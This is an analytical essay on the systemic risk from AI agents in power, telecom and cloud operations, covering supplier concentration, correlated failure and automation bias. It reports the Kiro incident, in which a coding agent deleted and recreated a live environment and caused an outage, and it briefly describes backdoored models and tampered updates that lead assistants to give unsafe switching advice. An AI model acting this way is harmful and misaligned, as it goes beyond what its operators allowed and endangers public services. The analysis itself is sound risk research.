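# AI Agents in Critical Infrastructure Operations as a Concentrated Systemic Risk

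## The argument and its terms

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as power, water, communications, transport, health care and finance, whose disruption would seriously harm the public. Operators are the organisations that run these systems. They have used statistical models and simpler kinds of machine learning for many years, and some are now adding AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a task over several steps and can use tools to act on other systems. The model usually comes from a model provider, a company that trains general-purpose AI models and supplies them to others, generally over the internet. Because there are few leading providers, a failure at one could affect many operators at once.

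Suppose that twenty companies, some running electricity grids and some running telephone and data networks, each use an agent to sort alarms, draft switching plans and schedule repair crews. They bought the agents from different vendors, but every agent sends its requests to the same model. On a hot afternoon, the provider of that model installs a faulty update, and within minutes all twenty agents stop answering. Control-room staff at each company go back to written procedures and older software. If only one company had lost its agent, its neighbours could have lent it engineers or spare capacity, but now they are short-handed too.

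This case is hypothetical, and it may end harmlessly, with staff coping and nobody outside noticing. It would be worse if the agents kept responding but gave wrong answers. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes how this could happen at a single transmission operator. An attacker tampers with a model update, or with a document that the operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action that appears to follow procedure, and staff who are short of time accept it. If twenty operators receive the same tampered update, they may all get the same bad advice.

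Official definitions of an agent are broad enough to cover both cases. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists an agent's parts as a model, tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows. Such a system is meant to run without continuous human intervention, but how much it may do on its own depends on the permissions its operator grants.

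"Systemic risk" has at least three meanings in this field. The oldest comes from finance. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace it through the study of bank runs to a much-cited definition by Kaufman and Scott, who describe it as the risk that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to its individual parts. The European Union's AI Act uses the term for risks from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use it for risks that arise from how AI changes behaviour, organisations and society.

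The finance meaning is the one that fits infrastructure, where the systemic risk is that a whole region loses electricity, rather than that one grid company has a problem. Hacker and colleagues object to the AI Act's approach on related grounds. They argue that a small AI system deep inside critical infrastructure could escape a threshold that catches a large model with few connections to other systems. The objection seems right for the twenty companies, because their risk depends on how many operators rely on the model and what they use it for. A modest model could do as much damage as a highly capable one.

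### The layers beneath an agent

An agent consists of at least five layers, often from different suppliers, though it looks like one product to its users. How far a fault spreads depends on the layer where it starts. Any layer that several operators rely on at the same time is a shared dependency.

The model's weights are at the bottom. They are the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's output for a given input. Every copy of the weights has the same faults, such as a type of question that the model gets wrong or a backdoor planted during training. This is true even if an operator runs its copy on its own machines, cut off from the internet. A fault may not show everywhere at once. As Thapa and colleagues point out, a backdoored model may pass ordinary validation if the test data lack the trigger, and a plain error can stay hidden until the right case turns up. Twenty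 operators would run into the fault together only if the same case reached them at the same time, which could happen in a heat wave or a large storm.

The second layer is the service that runs the model, taking in requests and sending back outputs. An outage here affects every customer at the same time, but not an operator that runs the same weights somewhere else. It is easy to notice because the agent stops. The service can also cause a fault that is harder to notice, when the provider replaces one version of the model with another and every customer's agent starts to behave differently.

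That service runs on a cloud, meaning data centres whose computers many companies rent. A cloud failure takes down the model service along with whatever else runs in the same data centres, which could include the operator's own software or a second provider's model that the operator keeps as a backup. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper mainly about British finance, describes the infrastructure that model providers rely on as even more concentrated than the providers themselves.

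Gateway and orchestration software comes next. The gateway passes requests to one model or another, and the orchestration software runs the agent's working loop. *Grid-Orch* (2026), which presents a research system for simulating local electricity grids, describes that loop. The model requests a tool, the software passes the request to the tool and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. Grid-Orch works with models from different providers, so a user can change model without rebuilding the rest. This protects against a fault in one model or service, but it also makes the software in the middle more important, because a tampered version of a popular orchestration library would reach operators that had chosen different models for safety. Orchestration software can also cause harm without an attacker. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate,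 a small orchestration flaw makes agents replan repeatedly until the traffic strains the system, and agents further down the line accept false outputs as true.

The top layer consists of connectors, the programs the agent uses to read from and write to the operator's systems: alarm lists, work orders, grid simulations and, where the operator allows it, live controls. Grid-Orch has 36 such tools. A connector fault will often affect only one operator, because the connector fits that operator's equipment, but it can affect many if a vendor has sold them the same connector.

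Connectors also limit the harm that every layer below can cause, because software output can become physical action only through them. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a design for a transmission operator's control room that keeps this limit low. The model may only propose actions. Separate software checks each proposal against a list of permitted actions and a fixed format, and proposals that pass run on a simulated copy of the grid. Twenty operators with this arrangement would still lose their agents on the bad afternoon, but none of the agents could have thrown a switch on the real grid.

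### Common cause and cascade

Systems can fail together in two ways. In a common-cause failure, one cause affects them all directly. If two pumps draw power from the same transformer and it burns out, both pumps stop. In a cascade, one failure causes the next. When a power line trips, for example, its current shifts to the neighbouring line, which can then overheat and trip as well.

The hypothetical afternoon starts as a common-cause failure. It would also become a cascade if a grid company without its agent were slow to relieve an overloaded line, and losing that line then cut power to a telephone network that another company's repair crews needed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that otherwise isolated failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models, infrastructure or decision pipelines. Such correlation need not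 involve a cascade. The difference matters in practice because spare capacity between neighbours can stop a cascade but does nothing about a common cause, and it helps less when the common cause has already weakened the neighbours.

Sharing a model matters even when it leaves no single operator worse off. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the twenty agents is out of service 1% of the time. If the outages are independent, the chance that at least one agent is down at a given moment is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. The chance that all twenty are down is 0.01^20, or one in 10^40, which is negligible. If every outage instead comes from the shared model, all twenty agents go down together, so the chance that at least one is down falls to 1% and the chance that all are down rises to 1%. Real operators would fall somewhere between these extremes.

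In both cases each company sees the same 1% in its own records. In this sense, *The AI Resilience Gap* says, firms acquire a dependency that they "cannot see from their own vantage point". The paper adds that they cannot reduce it through their own controls, which is too strong for infrastructure. An operator can keep a fallback, meaning a way of running by hand or with simpler automation when the agent is unavailable or untrusted, but it cannot make its neighbours keep one.

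### Four premises and a conclusion

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Agents hold real influence over how operators run their systems.
2. Few suppliers stand behind those agents.
3. Faults in a shared supplier or a shared model strike many operators together.
4. Fallbacks and buffers do not contain the result.

Therefore the risk is systemic: one fault could stop a whole system from providing its essential service.

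A weak premise weakens the conclusion. If agents only draft reports, a shared failure only disrupts paperwork. If there are many suppliers, a shared failure stays small. If faults rarely coincide, operators can deal with them one at a time and help one another. If fallbacks hold, staff in twenty control rooms have more work for an afternoon, but the power stays on. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that evidence for one step in a chain of failures does not automatically support the whole chain. Doubt also compounds, so someone who is 80% confident of each premise, given the ones before it, should be about 41% confident of all four.

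The premises are also matters of degree, and they can affect one another. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cyber agency and partners in six other countries, warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment safely without it. The more work an agent takes over, the less practice staff get at doing without it, so the first premise can strengthen the fourth. The same guidance gives some reason to doubt that the first premise held in December 2025, because it places large language models typically in business networks and simpler predictive models nearer the equipment. By May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners described agents as increasingly used across critical infrastructure, but advised organisations to use them only for low-risk tasks.

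The second and third premises are easy to run together. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) keeps them apart by naming two systemic risks. One is that critical functions depend on a small number of cloud and model providers. The other is that agents from different firms, with similar models and overlapping training data behind them, may converge on the same behaviour without any agreement. The distinction matters for remedies, since a contract with a second provider helps against an outage and may do little against an error that both providers' models make. (The paper's contrast with people, whose correlated behaviour is supposedly always intentional, does not hold up. Depositors in a bank run have agreed on nothing.)

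There is little direct evidence on how AI failures spread between infrastructure systems. Thapa and colleagues included 226 sources in their review and found 23 that addressed this, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. These counts measure published research and are a poor guide to how often failures happen, but with so few sources on how failures spread, much of the argument has to rest on outages of other shared software, laboratory tests of model errors and reasoning by analogy.

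### Earlier statements of the concern

The worry predates AI agents. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warned that an error in a leading model could bring an industry to a halt, and asked whether some critical infrastructure should be off-limits to such models. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, includes a section on market concentration and single points of failure. It found little research on predicting or mitigating such failures.

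In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues state the concern more briefly, as one of ten challenges that make AI risks hard to manage. They write that a small number of models underpin applications in health care, finance, education and other domains. A fault in one model can spread to every application that uses it, so a single vulnerability could cause failures in several sectors at once. They add that separately developed models may also share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways. Repairing a model after deployment is difficult because it disrupts the services that depend on it.

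This statement covers the second and third premises. It does not address whether agents influence the running of power grids or telephone networks, or whether operators could cope. Elsewhere in the report, Bengio and colleagues list measures that might help society absorb AI failures, including designs that preserve people's ability to maintain critical functions, but they find little concrete evidence on how well any of them work. The report therefore offers no firm support to either side on the fourth premise.

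Hacker and colleagues offer the most developed classification. They look for four features in a systemic risk: large scale, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual losses, possible irreversibility, and complex connections that let damage spread unpredictably. A regional blackout fits three of these well but irreversibility less well, because power normally returns, although any deaths the outage causes are permanent.

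They distinguish four levels at which AI can create such a risk. At the single-model level, many users adopt one model, and its failure affects them all. Hacker and colleagues explicitly mention critical infrastructure here and describe the result as a monoculture, a population of systems so alike that one fault can affect most of them. At the multi-model level, different models fail together because they share training data or design, as when trading systems herd during a market panic. At the model-platform level, feedback loops amplify harm from AI inside large online platforms. The usual example is recommendation algorithms that optimise for engagement. At the model-institution level, AI becomes part of how a public body or financial firm makes high-stakes decisions, as in predictive policing.

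The twenty companies began at the single-model level. If ten of them moved to another provider and both models then misread the same unusual grid fault, the problem would have moved to the multi-model level. The model-platform level has little to do with control rooms, but the model-institution level applies to them if an operator has arranged its shifts and training around an agent and can no longer easily remove it. The scheme does not distinguish between kinds of failure. An outage, a shared error and an attack can all start at the single-model level, but they differ a good deal in how much warning control-room staff get and how quickly anyone can fix them.

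## What AI agents already decide in grids, networks and clouds

The argument's first premise is that agents have real influence over how operators run their systems. This is hard to judge from announcements because infrastructure companies use the term "AI" for anything from an hourly demand forecast to an agent that changes live software.

### A scale of authority

Suppose that a power line will probably overload at five in the afternoon. Software can have five degrees of authority over the response.

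1. It informs. A screen shows the likely overload, and control-room staff work out what to do.
2. It recommends. The software proposes moving 80 megawatts of generation from one power station to another, and staff make the change themselves if they agree.
3. It acts after approval. The software prepares the instructions to both power stations and sends them when someone presses a button.
4. It acts within limits. The software may move up to 50 megawatts without asking, but needs permission for more.
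5. It acts alone. The software selects a remedy, carries it out and reports afterwards.

In practice the steps overlap. If staff approve every request without reading it, software at the third step has much the same authority as software at the fifth. The limits at the fourth step hold only if something other than the agent enforces them, such as separate software or account permissions.

A system's authority to act is separate from the kind of software it runs. A protection relay, the device that disconnects a faulty line, acts in a fraction of a second without human approval. Engineers accept this because the relay follows a fixed rule that they can test in advance, which is to open the breaker if the current exceeds a set value. Older machine-learning systems, such as demand forecasters, derive their rules from past data, but each performs one narrow task and usually outputs a number or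 a label. An agent built on a language model works out its own sequence of steps, so it may respond to an unfamiliar situation with a plan that nobody has tested.

Of these systems, the agent is also the most likely to depend on a model that many other companies use. A demand forecast that a utility trains itself can be badly wrong without affecting other companies' forecasts. Official definitions can hide this difference. According to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, the New York Public Service Commission has ordered the state's utilities to list their AI uses, and it counts any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. A demand forecast and an agent with access to live controls would each be one entry on such a list.

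### Power grids

Grid companies were studying these tools well before agents arrived. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, published a white paper on machine learning in real-time operations in November 2024. In August 2025, ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, gave a more detailed account of its own work in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). It was using two machine-learning tools, one to forecast how much energy the grid's batteries hold and the other to forecast demand from large customers that can adjust their consumption. Both tools average the results of several conventional models, mostly built from decision trees, and forecast from two hours to a week ahead. ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors in market prices, because its existing checks had missed some for more than six months.

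In the paper, ERCOT discussed language models only as something that might one day summarise grid data for staff and recommend emergency actions, such as cutting off some customers to save the rest of the system. It listed reasons for caution, including cybersecurity risks and the models' poor grasp of physical principles. Grid security standards also restrict ERCOT's use of cloud services. Because most leading models run in a cloud, this slows the adoption of agents in control rooms, but it also keeps out many of the shared dependencies that worry critics.

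Reports from 2026 describe wider use of much the same tools. In March, *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation for the regional reliability body in Texas, listed the real operational uses as inspecting lines with drones, forecasting demand, rating how much current a line can carry and monitoring vegetation. In its outline of how such a model works in real time, staff review each prediction before anyone makes a decision. Utilities in New York also use AI to predict outages and inspect equipment, Utility Dive reported in September, although the state's regulators said the true extent of its use "remains unclear". In October, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) described setting maintenance priorities and forecasting demand as typical applications. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had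 read and done, or why, which she identified as a constraint on wider deployment.

Nearly all of this falls within the first two steps of the scale, but forecasts still affect what operators do. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, is adopting a Google weather model to improve its demand forecasts. Its chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, told reporters that a one-degree difference in the forecast can shift the utility's power needs by about 100 megawatts, and that a shortfall on a very hot or cold day could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency purchases. If neighbouring utilities relied on the same weather model, they could all seek emergency power on the same afternoon, even with no agent involved and no software operating the controls.

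Santee Cooper also plans to use agents to "execute multi-step processes autonomously", Wilson said, according to Utility Dive. The utility declined to say which processes. The uses it has announced for Google's agent platform are in financial planning, so the plan is weak evidence that agents are coming into use in the control room.

The Genesis Mission, a US Energy Department programme to speed up research with AI and supercomputers, includes more direct work on control rooms. Its grid projects cover operations, studies of new grid connections and real-time support for staff, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). Some do not involve agents. For example, Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* presents a neural network for grid calculations that researchers validated on a year of operating data from the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec. Others use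 agents for planning. POWER Magazine reports that one project helps developers correct their applications to connect to the grid, and that grid operators consider 80% to 90% of these applications deficient.

The system in Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* comes closest to an agent for control-room staff. Language models coordinate several specialised agents, including one that schedules generation and another that simulates hurricanes and looks for equipment that could fail. Established engineering tools do the calculations, and the system checks the results before showing them to the user. GridMind gave consistently correct results with several different language models, but the tests used standard grid models, which are simpler than a real grid during a storm. It has no authority to act. *Control Room of the Future*, by Choi, describes a control-room alarm tool that is also meant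 to assist staff. The tool runs its model on the premises, so a provider's outage would not stop it.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) announced in July that it would test AI tools from Amazon's cloud business in its own grid operations centre. The tools are meant to help with decisions such as where to shut off power during a wildfire, with a person making the final choice. That arrangement may come under pressure because data centres can change their demand sharply within tens of milliseconds and, as PNNL engineer Todd Hay pointed out, people cannot work at that speed. Language models cannot either, since they usually need seconds to respond. The fastest decisions will therefore probably stay with relays and other fixed automation, while agents become an alternative to staff for decisions that now take minutes or hours.

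Software already decides, within set limits, how some data centres reduce their power use. Emerald AI's software takes requests from utilities and chooses which computing jobs to slow, pause or move elsewhere. The utility and the data centre agree in advance how large, long and frequent the reductions may be, and the data centre sets minimum levels that the software may not breach. Utility Dive reports that in a British test the software cut a data centre's load by more than a third in under a minute. Emerald AI describes the product as an orchestration and optimisation layer, which need not involve a language model. One Californian utility preparing a trial still insists on full control of the breaker that can disconnect the data centre.

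### Telephone and data networks

Telecoms operators have gone further, and they have a common scale for measuring how far. TM Forum, an industry association, defines six levels of network autonomy, which IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks* describes roughly as follows.

| Level | What the network's software does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Helps with monitoring, while staff carry out every changing task by hand |
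| 1 | Performs a specific, repetitive subtask that staff have configured in advance |
| 2 | Runs certain units by itself under fixed rules and in certain conditions |
| 3 | Senses changes and adjusts parts of the network under policies that staff can reprogram |
| 4 | Predicts problems and makes decisions across several parts of the network |
| 5 | Runs all services and parts of the network, including partners' parts, throughout their life |

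These levels measure how much of the work software does and give little information about who approves it. Even a Level 2 network has some software acting within limits, because its fixed rules run without a person in the loop.

Estimates of how autonomous telecom operators' networks are in 2026 disagree. In a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above, up from 19% a year earlier, and TM Forum places most operators between Levels 2 and 3. The consultancy Accenture found 79% at Level 0 or 1. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports both figures. Together they would leave no operators at Level 2, so at least one figure must be wrong or the two groups of companies must be very different. Bain's *Is Your Telco Winning the Race to Autonomous Networks?* concludes from self-assessments by 45 operators that most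 are at Levels 1 to 2 across their whole networks. In a 2025 survey, the IBM Institute for Business Value found an average level of 1.9, with 6% of operators at Level 4. NVIDIA's *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom* puts 88% of organisations at Levels 1 to 3, a range wide enough to be consistent with almost any of the other results.

These numbers rest largely on companies' assessments of themselves, and TM Forum has found its own assessment tool too subjective. The typical operator is probably near Level 2, with a few functions well ahead of the rest. Bain reports average scores of 3.9 for saving energy and 2.7 for managing faults, but only 1.9 for changing the configuration of network equipment. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* attributes the overwhelming majority of network outages to human error during such changes. Operators have therefore automated least where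 automation might prevent the most outages, though a faulty agent could also cause outages there. Bain blames the low score on old support systems and equipment from many vendors, so caution may be only a small part of the reason.

A high level of autonomy does not require a language model. T-Mobile's network made about 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected during a severe winter storm in January 2026, its technology chief told an industry conference. Mobile operators have used conventional optimisation software for this kind of work for years, so the example is better evidence of software's authority over mobile networks than of what agents do there. In TM Forum's survey, almost a third of respondents had brought generative AI into network operations, but most were still planning for both generative AI and agents.

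That may be changing quickly. In September, Daws (2026), in *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*, reported that the industry association was urging operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions as they moved AI into production. This suggests that the agents do more than write reports. In November, Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, described operators as pushing to deploy agents in their networks while the most advanced models exposed new security risks.

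### Clouds and the Kiro incident

Agents have the most authority in cloud computing, where everything they need to change is software. The large cloud companies sell agents that respond to incidents. These agents generally read logs and look for the cause of a fault without asking for approval, but they differ in whether they can then make the repair. At its launch in December 2025, Amazon's DevOps Agent drew up a repair plan and left engineers to carry it out, which puts it at the second step of the scale. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure SRE Agent describes a review mode, in which the agent waits for consent before it changes anything, and an autonomous mode, in which it makes changes within the permissions the customer has given it. The same product can therefore work at the third step or the fourth, depending on the customer's settings.

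In December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes to a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a 13-hour interruption followed, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that would normally have been required. Employees also described an outage involving a different Amazon coding tool.

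Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said no customer had contacted the company about the interruption. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS. It told The Decoder that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before taking any action.

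The two accounts of the December event are compatible. The newspaper's sources explain that Kiro deleted the environment, and Amazon explains that Kiro was able to because an engineer's role had broader permissions than anyone intended. Both were necessary for the outage. With correct permissions, the attempt to delete would have failed with an error message. If Kiro had attempted a more modest repair, the faulty role might have gone unnoticed for months. "User error, not AI" therefore leaves out Kiro's part in the outage. The claim that an AI brought down AWS exaggerates the damage, since computing, storage and hundreds of other services kept running.

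Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but an engineer fixing a small fault will usually hesitate before deleting a live system. Companies set staff permissions with that hesitation in mind, and they also assume that people work slowly enough for a colleague to notice a mistake. An agent that inherits those permissions has neither protection. According to The Decoder, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, and there are no public figures to check this against. But even if agents made mistakes no more often than people, inherited permissions would let each mistake reach as far as the user's account does. Amazon's remedy fits this view, since it now requires a second person to review access to live systems.

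Excessive permissions are common outside Amazon. In a survey of 1,889 organisations by the security firm Netwrix, 72% said their accounts had excessive permissions or that they were unsure what permissions the accounts had, and 41% said they let agents access sensitive data and perform vital tasks, according to Utility Dive. Netwrix sells products that manage such accounts, so it has an interest in the result, and its sample covers 60 industries, not just infrastructure. Agents may also be able to reach systems beyond their permissions, since several broke into outside systems during security tests in 2026.

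The Kiro incident supports the first premise because it is good evidence that an agent can have real authority over a live cloud system. It provides little evidence of systemic risk, because the agent worked for one company and the damage stayed within one service in one region.

### When staff accept advice unexamined

Critics of the systemic argument can reasonably reply that agents outside the cloud mostly advise. In power grids, this is true of almost every use that operators have described publicly. If a person makes every decision, that person can reject a bad recommendation, and the first premise looks weak in the sector where failures would matter most.

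The reply depends on whether people really check. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of one's own observation and judgement. It leads people to miss problems the aid doesn't flag and to follow its advice when it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both errors in a simulated flight task (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). Participants with a highly but not perfectly reliable aid did worse at monitoring than those with no aid. Some followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct.

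Those participants were not professionals, but experts are susceptible too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to just under 50%. Experience helped, but not enough to make expert review a dependable safeguard.

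Time pressure probably makes this worse. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do in a control room during a storm. They also found that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias. Problems the automation misses may be harder to guard against than wrong advice, because staff have no advice to question. In a small demonstration with simulated data, a model built by Dziho flagged 16 of the 21 points on a grid where voltage was at risk. Staff who had stopped checking for themselves would have missed the other five.

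Sean Burri, an infrastructure engineer at the American utility Dominion Energy, describes the opposite problem in an opinion piece for Utility Dive. He writes that employees used to manual control sometimes distrust machine recommendations and may ignore a forecast if they cannot see the reasons for it. Such distrust protects against bad advice but wastes good advice. It may not last, because staff have less reason to check an aid that has been right for months. There is little research on control-room staff who work with language-model agents, so it is uncertain how far the findings from cockpits and clinics apply to them.

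Even imperfect checks by staff can do a lot to limit the harm from a shared fault. Suppose twenty operators receive the same bad recommendation and staff at each have a 70% chance of catching it. If they catch it independently, about six operators will act on it, and the chance that all twenty will is negligible. The other fourteen could also warn them. But the checks would not be fully independent if the same heat wave had left every control room short of time, or if the bad advice looked right to anyone with the usual training.

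## How few suppliers stand behind the agents

The argument's second premise is that the agents depend on few suppliers. Market figures from 2025 and 2026 support this for businesses in general, but they are weaker evidence about infrastructure because none of them separates power companies, telephone companies or other operators from the rest of the economy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, says that nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed agents rely on the same three model providers, the same clouds or the same data sources.

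### Market shares

Trout and colleagues cite an estimate from other sources that over 80% of AI deployments of all kinds depend on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Surveys of businesses also find that a few suppliers dominate, but they differ on which one leads, partly because they measure different things.

Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, asked businesses in mid-2025 how much of their working AI ran on each company's models. Anthropic had 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20% and Meta 9%. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a16z, another venture-capital firm, measured spending instead and put OpenAI first, with about 56% of what large companies spend on models. a16z surveyed 100 chief information officers at some of the world's biggest companies, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise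 AI shifts to multi-model reality*. For 2026, these officers expected OpenAI to have 53% and Anthropic and Google 18% each.

More recent figures come from Ramp, a payments company that can see which AI firms its American business customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. Since only 56.8% paid for any AI, at least 28.6% of all the businesses, or half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Paying both protects a business from an outage at one only if the other can take over the same work. A firm that uses one to write software and the other to answer customers depends on both and has no backup for either task.

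Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that Ramp's sample covers more than 85,000 businesses and counts any payment for an AI product during the month. The sample is weak evidence about utilities. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic receive from the sample, and that these businesses are largely venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending Ramp can assign to a department. A water company with one agent for scheduling repairs barely affects these figures. If it bought the agent from a software vendor, it might not appear as a customer of any model provider.

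The cloud figures are better, though they too cover businesses in general. The analyst firm Synergy Research Group estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Amazon had 26% of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, for a total of 61% (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). The three had 63% a year earlier (Synergy Research Group, 2025, *Cloud Market Share Trends*). Anthropic, with 2%, and OpenAI, with about 1%, now appear in the cloud rankings, and Google is a leading supplier of both models and clouds. A failure at one company can therefore affect both the model and the cloud that an agent depends on.

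### The effective number of suppliers

Counting names overstates the choice when one supplier is much bigger than the others. Economists often use the Herfindahl index instead, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 when one supplier has the whole market and approaches 0 when many tiny suppliers divide it. Its inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of suppliers, meaning the number of equal-sized suppliers that would give the same index.

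Suppose that eight of the twenty companies in the earlier example use provider A, six use B, four use C and two use D. The shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10%, so the index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. The effective number of suppliers is about 3.3, although there are four providers. Now suppose that A, B and C all run their models on one cloud and D runs on another. At the cloud layer the shares are 90 and 10%, which gives an index of 0.82 and an effective number of about 1.2. An outage at A, the largest model provider, would stop eight agents, but an outage at the larger cloud would stop eighteen.

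The index is also the chance that two users, picked at random from a large market, have the same supplier. In a market with these shares, two operators would have a 30% chance of sharing a model provider and an 82% chance of sharing a cloud.

Applying the formula to the published shares gives the following results. The ranges allow for different ways of dividing the remaining share among smaller suppliers.

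| Market and measure | Source | Share of the top three | Effective suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, by business use, mid-2025 | Menlo Ventures | 77% | 4.3 to 4.7 |
| Models, by large companies' spending, as expected for 2026 | EMARKETER | 89% | 2.8 to 2.9 |
| Clouds, by business spending worldwide, third quarter of 2026 | Haranas | 61% | About 7 |

By this measure the cloud market is less concentrated than the model market. This is compatible with *The AI Resilience Gap*, which described the infrastructure behind the model providers as even more concentrated than the providers themselves, because the two claims concern different things. The cloud figure covers everything that businesses rent, from web hosting to payroll databases, and it includes Chinese companies that many Western operators would not consider. The published shares do not show which clouds run the leading models, which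 is what matters for agents.

A market-wide index can also hide concentration within one sector. If a single vendor supplied alarm software to most of the grid companies in a region and built it on one model, those companies would have roughly one effective supplier, however many the wider market had. A sector could also be less concentrated than the market, since strict security rules might lead it to avoid the most popular services. The index also treats suppliers as independent, although models from different companies may make the same mistakes.

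### Dependencies that an operator cannot see

An operator may not know how much it depends on a single model, even if it has read every contract it signed. Suppose a grid company buys an alarm assistant from one vendor and a maintenance planner from another. Both products may send their requests to the same model without either contract mentioning it. The company would then believe it has two independent suppliers, and its purchasing records would list only the two vendors.

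Anysphere, which makes the popular coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and sold it under its own name. The origin became public only after an independent developer identified the base model, according to congressional findings described in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A customer who used Composer 2 and kept a Moonshot model as a backup would have relied on much the same model for both.

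The software around the model can also be a shared dependency. Trout and colleagues mention a vulnerability that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have exposed customer data.

Backups are the usual answer to this problem. Trout and colleagues say, without giving a number, that most companies that build AI applications keep a "hot" backup, a second provider's model that is ready to take over at once. They argue that these backups limit the damage from a fault at any one provider, and that it also helps that each provider offers several families of models that fail in different ways. This is a strong argument against the second premise and probably holds for faults in a single model or service, but it is less convincing when the main model and the backup share a cloud or a gateway.

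Suppose, for illustration, that two model services are each down 1% of the time because of their own faults. If these failures are independent, both services are down at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If both also run on the same cloud, and that cloud is down 0.1% of the time, both are unavailable about 0.11% of the time, or nearly ten hours a year. The second provider still helps a good deal, since a single service would be down for about four days a year. But about nine-tenths of the remaining downtime comes from the cloud, which may not appear in either contract. A shared gateway would have the same effect.

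### What keeps the number small

The most basic reason there are so few suppliers is that training a leading model is very expensive, and it costs the same whether ten customers use the model or ten million. A provider with many customers can spread that cost across them, while a newcomer has to find the money before it has any customers.

Buyers also prefer the best models, at least for difficult work. Four of the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5% of spending in Ramp's October data, slightly more than the month before, even though the average price of AI use had fallen 21% in a month and cheaper models were available. Operators have reason to do the same, because a wrong answer in a control room can cost far more than the model.

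Integrating an agent makes it harder to change suppliers. An operator that has connected an agent to its alarm lists and work orders, tested it and trained staff to use it must repeat much of that work with a new model. IANS reports that the food-delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators it could take up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but that it could move most of its other uses to new models almost immediately. An agent that recommends switching actions on a grid is probably closer to the embedded case, because the operator would have to test the replacement before trusting it.

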